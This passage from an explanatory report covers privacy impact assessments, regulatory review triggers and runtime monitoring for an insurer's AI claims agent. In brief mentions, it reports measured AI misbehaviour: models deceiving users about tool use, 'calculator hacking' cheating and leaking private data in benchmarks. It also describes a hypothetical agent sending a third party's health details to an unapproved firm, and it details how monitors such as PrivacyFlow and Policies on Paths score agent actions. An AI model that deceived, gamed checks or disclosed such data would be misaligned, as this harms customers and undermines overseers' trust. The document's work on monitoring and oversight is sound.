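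It would do better to test the agent on 200 different invented claims from separated couples. If the agent never discloses the address, the upper limit on the disclosure rate for this group is about 1.5%. With four such claims a year, that means at most 0.06 disclosures a year, or one in about 17 years. This result is much stronger and takes a fifth as many tests, but it depends on the invented claims being realistic and on somebody having thought of separated couples.

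To account for problems nobody has thought of, Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next run will contain a new kind of failure. They tried their method on records of about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. The chance of a new kind started at about 15% and was still just under 10% after 3,000 sessions. Claims handling differs from coding, but the insurer should probably expect new kinds of failure well after its first 1,000 tests.

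Their method also treats all failures alike, whether the agent reveals a telephone number or a hiding place. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that no kind of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. For the most severe disclosures, the insurer should therefore rely mainly on restricting the agent. If the database tool never returns the husband's new address, the agent cannot get it from the database. The insurer then only has to test that the tool works and that the address does not reach the agent through an email.

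### What do recorded tasks and a staged release add?

Using recorded tasks helps make the mix of test tasks realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a test based on real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They used the replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave in 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools, and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

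Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. In the worst case, the team predicted that a kind of cheating it calls calculator hacking would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Errors of this size matter for a DPIA. If the insurer forecast one stray flow in 2,000 claims, or 20 a year, and was wrong by a factor of five, it could have 100.

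Recorded conversations nevertheless gave better forecasts than a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, forecasts from recorded conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. On average, though, forecasts from recorded conversations were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, which an insurer launching its first agent can't do because it has no previous rates.

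Williams and colleagues did not study privacy, and their main tests left out business customers. Their largest errors came mostly from differences between the test environment and the real one. Such differences could be a bigger problem for the insurer, because its agent depends on calendars, search results and other people's replies. The insurer can replay last year's email about a broken stairlift, but not the follow-up question a repairer might ask.

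In a staged release, the agent works with real claims and live tools but has little freedom at first. For example, it could draft every message for three months while staff decide what to send, which would give the insurer about 10,000 drafts. If none contained a stray flow, the upper limit on the rate of stray flows would be 0.03%, or 12 a year, as long as the reviewers caught every mistake. At two minutes a draft, the checks would take about 333 hours. Any stray flow they found would stay inside the company, unless it was in a web search or a booking that the agent had already made.

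The order of the stages affects what the insurer can learn. Li and colleagues note that people who try a system early may use it differently from later users. If the insurer starts with claims about blocked gutters because they seem safe, even thousands of good results will be little evidence of how the agent handles claims that mention a stroke. The insurer should include some of the harder claims while staff are still checking every draft.

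A staged release doesn't postpone the DPIA, because the agent processes real customers' data from the first draft. The insurer has to base its first likelihood scores on invented and recorded claims, and can correct the scores after each stage before giving the agent more freedom.

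## When must an assessment be reopened?

Testing and a staged release give the insurer evidence for its first DPIA, but the agent keeps handling claims long afterward. Article 35(11) of the GDPR, in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, covers this later period. It requires the controller, where necessary, to review whether it is processing data in accordance with the DPIA, at least when there is "a change of the risk represented by processing operations".

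Read literally, this review is narrower than a new DPIA. The insurer compares what the agent does with what the document describes, and if they differ, it changes the agent or the document. But the risk can grow even while the agent follows the DPIA exactly, for example because more customers start to mention their health, and the insurer wouldn't detect the increase from this comparison. It should therefore also check its risk scores, because it relied on them when it decided to accept the remaining risk.

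The words "at least" make a change of risk the minimum trigger for a review. The GDPR sets no interval for routine reviews, no deadline for a review after a change, and no method for controllers to find out that the risk has changed.

If the insurer plans a change itself, it may need to assess the change before making it. According to WP 248, existing processing needs a DPIA if it changes significantly, and Article 35(1) requires that assessment before the processing starts. The insurer should assess a new tool before connecting it, but can review an unexpected change afterwards.

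### Four changes to the insurer's agent

Suppose the insurer launches the agent with the nine decisions in its table, which define the permitted range.

| Change | Example | Is a review needed? | Who would notice first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new flow inside the permitted range | The agent books a repairer who has just signed up on the usual terms | Usually not | The booking company, which has no reason to object |
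| A flow outside the permitted range | After a software update, the booking form accepts free text and the agent mentions a stroke in it | Yes | Whoever checks the tool's log, or the repairer |
| Slow drift inside the range | The agent used to request old claims notes on 5% of claims and now does so on 40% | Yes, once the risk has changed | Nobody, unless someone counts the requests |
| A new model or tool | The insurer replaces the language model or adds a payment tool | Yes, before the change goes live | The insurer's engineers, unless the model's host made the change |

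A review for every new repairer would defeat the point of approving a range. But an event inside the range can show that the range was wrong from the start. For example, a policyholder might complain that the agent sends appointment times to an email account that her abusive former partner can read. The risk has not changed, because he could already read the account at launch, but the insurer now knows about it. The only minimum trigger in Article 35(11) is a change of risk, but the phrase "where necessary" is wide enough to include new knowledge. It would be strange if a controller could ignore a danger because it had always existed.

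Whether a flow outside the range calls for a review depends on whether the DPIA allowed for it. Suppose the insurer estimated that 20 replies a year would include unnecessary health information. If staff find the third such reply in June, they have to deal with the disclosure, but they learn nothing new about the risk. The stroke in the booking form is different. The insurer scored the risk on the assumption that software made such a message impossible, so one case is enough to show that the safeguard failed. The incident may also be a personal data breach. Article 33 requires the controller to report a breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The insurer may therefore have to report the incident before it finishes, or even starts, its review.

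Drift is harder to notice because the agent has permission for every request it makes. It might request old notes more often because its memory contains many cases where they helped. The more notes the model reads, the more likely its replies are to include something from them. The change is easy to see if somebody counts the requests. The agent handles about 3,300 claims a month, so a rise from 5% to 8% of claims would mean roughly 267 requests instead of 167, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 25.

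A change in the rate of rare disclosures is much harder to detect. At one in 2,000 claims, the insurer would expect 1.7 a month. If it started a review after any month with five or more, it would have a false alarm about once every three years when the rate had not changed. But if the true rate doubled, only about 24% of months would reach five, and the insurer would wait four months on average for an alarm, even if staff caught every disclosure. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms. The insurer should therefore also count common events that make a disclosure more likely, such as requests for old notes.

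A new tool is the clearest case for review. A payment tool would add a fourth outward channel to the table, giving the insurer three more pairings to decide. A new model doesn't change the table, but the insurer has to repeat its tests before switching because it estimated the likelihood scores by testing the old model.

The insurer may not know that the model has changed. Some hosts let customers request a model by a general name and then choose which version to run. The model can then change without anyone at the insurer deciding it should. Where the host offers fixed versions, the insurer should use one and ask for a contract term requiring notice before the host retires it. Suppliers' changes can also lower the risk, as Microsoft's did before the 2025 revision of the Dutch Copilot assessment.

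### California's deadlines

California's rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026, are more exact. Businesses covered by the state's main privacy law must assess certain risky uses of personal information before starting them. According to Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, a business must review each assessment at least once every three years and update it as necessary. After a "material change", it must update the assessment as soon as feasible and within 45 calendar days.

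A change is material if it creates new negative impacts, makes known impacts more serious or more likely, or weakens the safeguards. The examples in myctrl.tools' *7155(a)(3)* include a new purpose, a change in the minimum information the business needs, and risks that consumers raise, for instance if many of them complain. This partly solves the problem of the abusive former partner, since complaints can count as a material change even if the processing stays the same. An October 2025 article in the National Law Review suggests that a large increase in the volume of data, or a change of technology, may count too.

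By this definition, the faulty booking form would be a material change because it weakened a safeguard, but a new repairer on the usual terms would not. A new model would probably count if tests showed that it leaked more than the old one. If it leaked less, the business could wait for the three-year review. The GDPR, however, refers to any change of risk, which would include a reduction.

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed that businesses update their assessments "immediately". According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency changed this to 45 days to give businesses time to ask the relevant employees how a change affects the risks and safeguards. That is a long time for an agent, which at the insurer's volume would handle about 4,900 claims before the update was due.

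The agency also dropped a proposal that a business should update its assessment when the benefits of the processing diminish. Suppose the insurer improved its old web form until it could do nearly everything the agent does. The agent's risk to customers would be the same, but there would be much less reason to accept it. A business in California could wait until its next routine review to reconsider whether the risk was still justified. The GDPR's minimum trigger does not clearly cover this case either, although every DPIA includes an assessment of necessity and proportionality.

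The 45 days run from the date of the material change, not from its discovery, so a business can miss the deadline when an agent's behavior drifts gradually. If a quarterly check showed that requests for old notes had passed an acceptable level 60 days earlier, the deadline would have expired before anyone knew about the change. The business could reply that a gradual change has no single date, and the definition does not settle the point. Setting a threshold in the assessment beforehand, such as requests for old notes in 10% of claims in any month, would give the change a date and require someone to look for it.

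California also requires records that would show whether a business reopens its assessments. According to Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026), a business must keep every version of an assessment for as long as the processing continues or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is later. Starting in April 2028, it must also report to the agency how many assessments it conducted or updated. Its service providers must give it the facts it needs for an assessment, which would help a company that depends on its model host for information.

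Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess risky processing that began before the regulations took effect and continues. Much of a California insurer's data is also exempt. Francis and Gluck point out that the state's privacy law applies to insurers only for information that the Insurance Code does not cover, such as data about job applicants or website visitors who have not applied for a policy. The privacy law therefore probably does not cover claims emails.

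### What counts as a change under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A company that uses the system is a deployer. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Before supplying one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

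| Provision | Who must act | What leads to a new assessment or update | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Provider | No particular event, because the process continues throughout the system's life | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | The deployer considers that a listed element has changed or is out of date | December 2027 |
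| Articles 3(23) and 43(4), substantial modification | Provider | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The definition applies already, but has little effect before the high-risk rules do |
| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | Data about how the system performs in use | Little effect before the high-risk rules apply |

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. Most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. So of the EU rules compared here, only the GDPR's single sentence on review binds a controller today.

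The insurer's agent may never come under the high-risk rules, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not household claims. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) warns more broadly, in its table of common agents, that a customer service agent may become high-risk if a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. The insurer should check again whether the rules apply if it gives the agent more to do, such as suggesting health insurance premiums.

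In that case, the insurer would also need a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups of people it may affect, the risks to them, the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. If the deployer considers during use that any of these elements has changed, it must update the information. The list is more specific than Article 35(11), but the deployer still judges whether something has changed, and the list does not include recipients or data flows. A new category of repairer might therefore require a review of the DPIA but no update to the fundamental rights assessment. The Act lets the fundamental rights assessment build on the DPIA, so a deployer could keep both in one file and review them together.

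Article 9 has no such list of triggers. It requires a "continuous iterative process" with regular review and updating, so the provider has to keep looking even if nobody has reported a change. Article 72 supports this by requiring the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly from deployers. Kaptein and colleagues go further by presenting the automatic recalculation of risk during each task as a form of Article 9 risk management. Current practice seems far from either idea. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) says that organisations declare compliance at deployment and that it is "never re-evaluated" against what the system really does. This is a sweeping claim from a paper that proposes its own monitoring framework.

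### When does drift become a substantial modification?

Under Article 3(23), a change made after the sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment.

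Nannini and colleagues apply this to agents by distinguishing three situations. Choosing tools from a documented list, or using information retrieved during a task, does not count as a modification if the provider foresaw, tested and assessed that behaviour. An agent that retrains its own model on new data after launch may well be substantially modified. They find the third situation, "emergent behavioral drift", the most difficult, such as when an agent combines tools in ways nobody expected or its memory gradually changes how it works.

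The second run of the insurer's original agent is hard to classify as either anticipated behaviour or drift. Web search and email were both on the documented list, but nobody had documented combining them to share medical information with a stranger. The classification depends on how precisely the provider described the permitted uses. A provider could avoid reassessment by writing a vague description, which would make almost any behaviour look anticipated. This is harder to do if somebody enforces the condition that the provider must also have tested and assessed the behaviour.

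Older product law offers little help. Under the European Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules, a product with updated software counts as new if three conditions are met: the update alters the product's intended functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate; the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues note that this test suits firmware updates. It fits poorly when an agent's memory grows, because the agent receives no update and nobody supplies it again. The paper calls this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

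The proposed solution is mostly engineering. The provider should save versions of the agent's tool list, memory and rules at set intervals, compare its behaviour with the baseline recorded at the first assessment, and start a reassessment automatically when the difference passes a threshold. Staff would then follow a written procedure to decide whether the change is a substantial modification. Without saved versions, the provider cannot tell drift from ordinary variation between runs. For the insurer, a rise in requests for old notes could come from changes in the agent's memory or from a month of unusually complicated claims. The insurer could find out which by running the same test claims through the agent with January's memory and with June's.

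Saved versions of the agent's memory also create a privacy problem. If the agent has learned about the husband's stroke, every saved version may contain that fact, even after the insurer has deleted it from the live system. The AEPD wants strict retention periods for memory and a way to erase people's data from it. The insurer could remove personal details before saving a version, but then the tests might not reproduce the drift exactly. It may be better to design the memory to keep general lessons about handling claims and no facts about customers.

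In April 2026, before the postponement, Nannini and colleagues concluded that providers could not place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They described this as the law at the time, not a future risk, but it is now better read as a warning about December 2027. Because the conclusion concerns untraceable drift, a provider that fixes the model version, limits the memory and logs every tool call has a much better case. They add, however, that there are no mature methods yet for evaluating drift in systems of several agents.

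### Continuous risk management with fixed data rules

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that DPIAs assume a fairly stable set of operations, with updates after clearly identifiable changes. An agent's operations may not be stable, and changes to them may not be clearly identifiable. The GDPR requires reviews, but they think these work best if the controller expects to revise the DPIA repeatedly, and the AI Act does not make that explicit when it refers deployers to their DPIA duty.

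Gardhouse and colleagues then compare two of the Act's duties for providers. Risk management under Article 9 is continuous, but data governance under Article 10 concerns the data sets used to train, validate and test a system, so the provider does most of it before launch. For example, it might check where old claims emails came from and why the insurer collected them. But an agent also obtains data while it works. If it discovers a medical detail in the middle of a claim, nobody can have cleaned or coded that detail beforehand. They conclude that continuous risk assessment without continuous data governance "leaves a gap".

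The argument is persuasive as a criticism of the AI Act, but less so as a description of EU law overall. The GDPR's rules on purpose limitation and data minimisation apply every time the insurer's agent opens a record, and Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the Act leaves the regulation of personal data mainly to the GDPR. EU law lacks a duty to check continuously whether the agent follows those rules. Article 35(11) of the GDPR could provide one, but only if controllers read "where necessary" broadly.

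Responsibility is also split awkwardly. The companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models have continuous duties, but they rarely see what happens at a particular insurer. The deployer chooses the tools and permissions, but according to the paper, its only duties relevant to the system's performance are logging and monitoring. At the insurer, the people who answer complaints and read the agent's logs probably have the most useful information. The DPIA should name one of them who can demand a review, or even stop the agent until the review is finished.

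Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues think this leaves out harm that emerges unexpectedly in use. The stairlift email might still be covered, since a provider could prevent it by designing an email tool with a closed list of recipients. A tool that the deployer connects later is a better example of their concern.

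### Approving changes in advance

The exception in Article 43(4) resembles an existing US system for medical devices. A manufacturer must normally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed method.

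The FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The example of a wearable heart monitor shows what they might contain. The insurer could use the same structure for its DPIA.

| Part of the plan | Heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms | Insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the software twice a year with recordings from more patients over 75 | Replace the language model with a newer version from the same host |
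| Modification protocol | Keep test recordings separate from training data, set a minimum accuracy for each age group, and explain how to release the update and inform users | Run new test claims, set a maximum rate of stray flows, have staff check all drafts for two weeks, and keep the old model available |
| Impact assessment | Compare the benefits and risks of the new version with those of the old one, including the combined effect of several updates | Compare likely disclosures, errors and delays under both models, including the effect of any tool changes since launch |

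The protocol is the most demanding part because the manufacturer has to commit to a pass mark before it knows the result. If the retrained monitor misses too many irregular rhythms in patients over 75, the manufacturer cannot release that version under the plan. It also cannot use the plan to add a quite different function, such as detecting sleep apnoea. The FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific, testable changes.

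Such a plan would make the insurer's reviews faster and more honest. Hosts replace their models often, and a team that has already paid for a new one will be tempted to accept whatever the tests show. A maximum rate written down six months earlier would make that harder to do. The plan could also cover new categories of repair firm, with standard contract terms and a fixed list of data for each.

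The legal effect would be weaker than in the American system. The FDA examines and authorises a plan, whereas a supervisory authority normally sees a DPIA only if the controller has to consult the authority or an investigation begins. The GDPR also does not exempt planned changes from review, so the insurer would still have to check after each update whether the risk had changed. An authority could later decide that the plan was too loose.

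The plan also could not cover the agent's runtime choices in the same way. The insurer has time to test a new model before using it on real claims, and can reject it or go back to the old one. When an agent decides to email a stairlift firm, the disclosure follows within seconds. The insurer has no version to test, nobody is there to apply the protocol, and the insurer cannot take the email back. A plan could list the kinds of email the agent may send, but that list would only restate the permitted range.

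Drift is somewhere in between, and the insurer can handle part of it as a planned update. It could freeze the agent's memory for a month at a time and collect new lessons in a separate file. At the end of the month, staff would remove personal details, run the test claims with the new memory, and release it only if it passed. The memory would then change only on known dates, and the plan could set the conditions for each release. The agent would learn more slowly, and the insurer would still have to watch for changes in the claims themselves, such as a growing number of customers who mention an illness.

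## Can risk be reassessed while the agent is running?

An agent's email leaves within seconds of the decision to send it, so only software could assess the risk in time. In dynamic risk assessment, software recalculates risk during operation from what a system is doing and has done. Engineers developed this method for aircraft and other machines that face situations nobody planned for, and researchers have since applied similar ideas to AI agents.

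### How engineers leave conditions open

Safety authorities traditionally certify software in its final form, which does not work for a system that reconfigures itself in use. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed starting from an assurance case, a document that sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two. In Rushby's version, the argument has the form

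A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R.

If the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, the system S meets the requirement R. Engineers prove this before launch, and software checks whichever assumptions it can during operation.

The insurer's DPIA depends on such assumptions, including that the booking form accepts only codes. After a software update added a free-text field to the form, the agent sent a message about a stroke. A program that inspected the form before each booking would have stopped that message.

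Other assumptions are much harder to check. The autopilot of a Boeing 777 near Perth reacted wildly in August 2005 to almost random data from a navigation unit. The unit had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its software assumed that at most one could be faulty. Rushby notes that software cannot always detect which components are faulty. The insurer has a similar problem with separated couples, because its database may not show that a husband has moved out.

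An automatic response can also be more dangerous than the fault. In 1997, the displays of an American Airlines Airbus went blank because the software classed a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset the system. The reading was correct, and the pilots lost their displays while trying to regain control. If a flood hit a retirement village, a program that treated a sudden rise in medical details as a malfunction might stop the agent's replies when customers needed them most.

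*Conditional safety certification of open adaptive systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2013) describes certificates for machines that connect to each other in use. For example, a farmer may let a baler from one manufacturer steer a tractor from another, and nobody can test every pairing beforehand. An expert can certify that the baler steers safely if the tractor meets a condition, such as having sufficiently reliable speed control. Software checks the condition when the farmer connects the two machines. If the tractor does not meet it, the baler switches to a more limited mode that the expert has also approved.

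*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) extended the idea to a system's whole life, using an example from aviation. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney describes a safety case as "an active document" that people should update as they learn about hazards and safeguards. This contradicts an older view, summarised in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), that an argument that needs updating after launch was invalid from the start. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) links safety measurements taken in operation to the safety case. But practical applications are still scarce, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which is about robots that work alongside people.

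In all of this work, people prepare the argument in advance but leave some conditions to be checked while the system runs. The insurer could write its DPIA the same way, giving the agent two levels of freedom. The agent could send a reply by itself if it had read no health information, the policy covered only one adult, and the address had not changed for a year. Otherwise, it could only draft the reply, and a member of staff would decide whether to send it. The official who signs the DPIA would approve both levels, and software would select one for each reply.

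### Policies on Paths

Kaptein and colleagues want software to score every action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Their framework, which they call "Policies on Paths", treats each policy as a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

It has four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, with details such as its registered purpose and risk class.
- P is the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has completed on this task.
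- s\* is the proposed action, such as an email with its address and text.
- Σ is the state of the organisation, for example which agents have read which kinds of data.

The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must produce the same output so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

One of the policies guards against exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data from an organisation. The organisation labels its data by sensitivity, and the software records the highest label the agent has touched during the task. If the agent then tries to send anything outside, that action's score is the recorded label divided by the top of the scale. An action that sends nothing outside scores 0. Suppose the insurer uses a scale up to 5 and labels its notes on past claims 4. Once the agent has read about the husband's stroke in those notes, an email to the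 stairlift firm scores 4/5 = 0.8. If it had read only a calendar labelled 1, the email would score 0.2.

Under this rule, the score doesn't depend on the recipient or the content of the message. An email telling the policyholder that the repairer will come on Wednesday would also score 0.8 if the agent had read the old notes first. The insurer would therefore need further policies to distinguish a routine reply from a harmful disclosure.

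The software combines the scores of all the policies into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Another policy limits the length of a task, and its score rises steadily with each step, reaching 1 at the limit. If the limit is 50 steps and the agent has taken ten, the score is 0.2. Combined with the 0.8 for exfiltration, the total is 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.84. Depending on the organisation's thresholds, the software lets the action through, pauses the task, or ends it. During a pause, it can ask a person for approval or add a hint to the model's input.

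The formula gives a correct probability only if policy violations are independent. It also penalises organisations for having many policies, since ten policies that each give a score of 0.05 produce a total of 0.40. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of policies could block an action that no single policy would block. They recommend first running new policies without enforcing them and comparing the results with recorded tasks.

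Kaptein and Khan's paper contains no experiments. Both are affiliated with Kyvvu, which sells this kind of software, and the paper uses Kyvvu's product as the reference implementation. The framework is therefore best read as a careful design proposal whose effect on real agents is unknown.

### How small risks build up

A risk that looks negligible at each step can matter over a whole task. If each step has a 0.5% chance of a violation and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 20 steps is

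1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

At 40,000 claims a year, that would affect about 3,800 claims.

The steps of one claim are probably not independent, because the same model takes all of them after reading the same email. Without assuming independence, the chance of at least one violation could be as low as 0.5%, if all 20 steps always go wrong together, or as high as 10%, if no two ever do. The average is 0.1 violations per claim in either case, but dependence affects whether many customers suffer one violation each or a few suffer many.

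Kaptein and colleagues use the score of a task's last step for the whole task instead of adding up the steps, reasoning that each policy already takes the path into account. This works only if a policy still gives a high score after the dangerous step, which the exfiltration rule does not. If the software let the stairlift email through at 0.8 and the agent finished by checking the calendar, the last step would score 0 under this rule, and so would the task. The insurer should record the highest score of any step as well.

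The task scores count towards a risk budget, which limits the expected number of violating tasks at any moment across all of an organisation's agents. If the budget were 0.1 and the insurer's agent had 50 claims in progress, their average score could be no more than 0.002. A single routine reply that scored 0.8 would use eight times the entire budget.

### Rating the agent instead of the action

In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose a system whose first component is a risk index for the agent as a whole. They did the work in the model risk management team at Barclays, the British bank. The index rates an agent on autonomy, adaptability and continuity, using four criteria for each, scored from 0 to 3. The three dimensions have equal weight, so the index is the total score divided by 36. Agents with a higher index get more controls and more frequent monitoring.

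The insurer's agent might score 10 for autonomy, 3 for adaptability and 2 for continuity. Its index would be 15/36 ≈ 0.42, in the second of four tiers. Adding long-term memory might raise continuity to 9 and the index to 0.61, in the third tier. That would be a good reason to watch the agent more closely. But none of the dimensions measures how sensitive the data are, so an agent that reads medical records could get the same index as one that reads weather reports.

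Other parts of MI9 do respond to events during a task. For example, MI9 can reassess an agent's permissions when the agent's goal changes. Wang and colleagues report high detection rates with few false alarms in 1,000 invented scenarios, but a language model wrote the records of the agents' actions.

Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts framework, published in early 2026, sets rules for an agent and the probability with which the agent must keep them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) explains that one violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, while an agent may break a soft rule if it recovers within a fixed number of steps. The insurer could make "no more than two database lookups per email" a soft rule, but most rules about disclosure would have to be hard, because the agent cannot take back an email.

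The framework also includes a drift score between 0 and 1. By default, 60% of the score reflects broken rules and 40% reflects how far the agent's mix of actions has moved from a baseline. In the previous section's example, the agent's requests for old claims notes rose from 5% to 40% of claims. Every request was within the rules, so if the insurer measured only whether each claim involved a request, this change would add just 0.06 to the score. An alarm set at 0.2 would not go off, so the insurer would still need its count of requests.

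### PrivacyFlow

Staab and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research, use a language model to assess the agent's plan before the agent acts. Their system, PrivacyFlow, works in six phases. In the stairlift case, it might proceed like this:

1. **Triage (phase 0).** The model rates each item of data on a four-level scale, with sensitive facts about third parties at the top. It would put the husband's stroke there.
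2. **Planning (phase 1).** It writes a plan and lists which data each recipient would get, where the data came from, and what the recipient already knows.
3. **Inference (phase 2).** It simulates what each recipient could work out. From an address and a broken stairlift, the firm could infer that someone there has trouble with stairs.
4. **Flow analysis (phase 3).** It checks whether each flow fits the context in which the data originated. The husband's medical history reached the insurer through an old claim, not for sharing with a repair firm.
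5. **Verdict (phase 4).** It decides to execute the plan, block it, or consult the user. It can also send the plan back for changes, such as leaving out the stroke.
6. **Execution (phase 5).** A separate model carries out the approved plan.

The verdict depends on the risk that remains and on how useful the action is.

| Remaining risk | Low usefulness | Medium usefulness | High usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
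| Minimal | Execute | Execute | Execute |
| Moderate | Block | Consult | Consult, or execute with constraints |
| High, for the user | Block | Block | Consult |
| High, for someone else | Block | Block | Block |

Under these rules, PrivacyFlow should block an email that mentions the stroke, even if the email would get the lift repaired sooner. It might allow one that contains only the address and the make of the lift. That email would be much better, but it would still breach the insurer's DPIA, which prohibits any contact with an unapproved firm. The insurer would have to give PrivacyFlow its list of approved recipients, because the system otherwise infers from context who may receive which information.

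Staab and colleagues tested six models on PrivacyBench, their set of 986 task sequences. Each model worked first as an ordinary agent and then with PrivacyFlow, in which it normally served as both planner and executor.

| Model | Sequences without a leak, ordinary agent | Sequences without a leak, PrivacyFlow | Average task success (0–1), before and after | Tasks on which PrivacyFlow consulted the user |
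|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.846 → 0.759 | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.970 → 0.942 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.964 → 0.909 | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.922 → 0.766 | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.892 → 0.780 | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.902 → 0.716 | 63.4% |

PrivacyFlow reduced the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%, far more than the simple privacy instruction in the same study. With every model, at least 18% of sequences still contained a leak.

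Better privacy explains only part of the loss in task success. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow introduced 240 new task failures, but 201 of them were on tasks where the agent leaked nothing with or without it. Most of these were incomplete or incorrect actions, such as an email without a necessary detail. Each sequence also took about four times as long, which may be acceptable for a claims email but not for a live chat.

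PrivacyFlow's consultations could take up a lot of the insurer's staff time. If staff had to answer one question on 89.4% of claims at two minutes each, they would spend about 1,190 hours a year, almost as much as the 1,330 hours needed to check one email on every claim. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's consultation rate, they would spend about 41 hours. Counting approved consultations as successes raises GPT-5.4's share of leak-free sequences to 98.2%. But the "user" was another language model that accepted most proposals, so this figure is weak evidence of how well people would judge them.

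### Where do the probabilities come from?

The 0.8 in the exfiltration rule comes from a label of 4 out of 5 that somebody gave the old claims notes. If the insurer had used a ten-point scale and chosen 7, the same email would have scored 0.7. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem. If the scores were calibrated, about 70 of every 100 actions that scored 0.7 would be violations. For now, Kyvvu's software uses its scores to indicate severity, because nobody has enough labelled records to calibrate them.

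The insurer could ask staff to review recorded actions and mark violations. This would work reasonably well for high scores, but low scores raise the same problem as rare leaks in testing. Reviewing even 1,000 actions could not show whether a score of 0.5% should have been nearer 0.2% or 1%. The staff would also have to agree on what counts as a violation, for example whether telling a repairer that a customer cannot manage the stairs is one.

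PrivacyFlow uses categories such as "moderate" and "high", which avoid false precision but can still be poorly calibrated. The six models had the same tasks and almost the same planning instructions, yet their consultation rates ranged from 3.1% to 89.4%. One model may label a data flow uncertain when another labels it safe or blocks it. The insurer would have to test each model's judgements separately.

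### Can a number stand for harm to a person's rights?

A probability of violation is only half of a risk score in the EDPB's sense, because it leaves out severity. Kaptein and colleagues say it would be trivial to add a cost for each kind of violation, but somebody would still have to decide how many unnecessary telephone numbers are as bad as one address disclosed to a violent former partner. With a single budget, good results on telephone numbers could make up for disclosing that address.

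The budget also differs from a DPIA in whose risk it measures. Kaptein and colleagues want to balance completed tasks against an organisation's legal, data-breach and reputational costs, whereas the insurer's DPIA has to assess the risk to customers and their families. These risks often go together, but an unnecessary disclosure that nobody discovers may cost the insurer nothing and still harm the husband.

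Some legal conditions, such as the need for an exception before using health data, don't depend on probability. The insurer should therefore forbid telling a repair firm about a stroke and use scores only to choose among lawful actions, for example to decide which drafts a person should check first.

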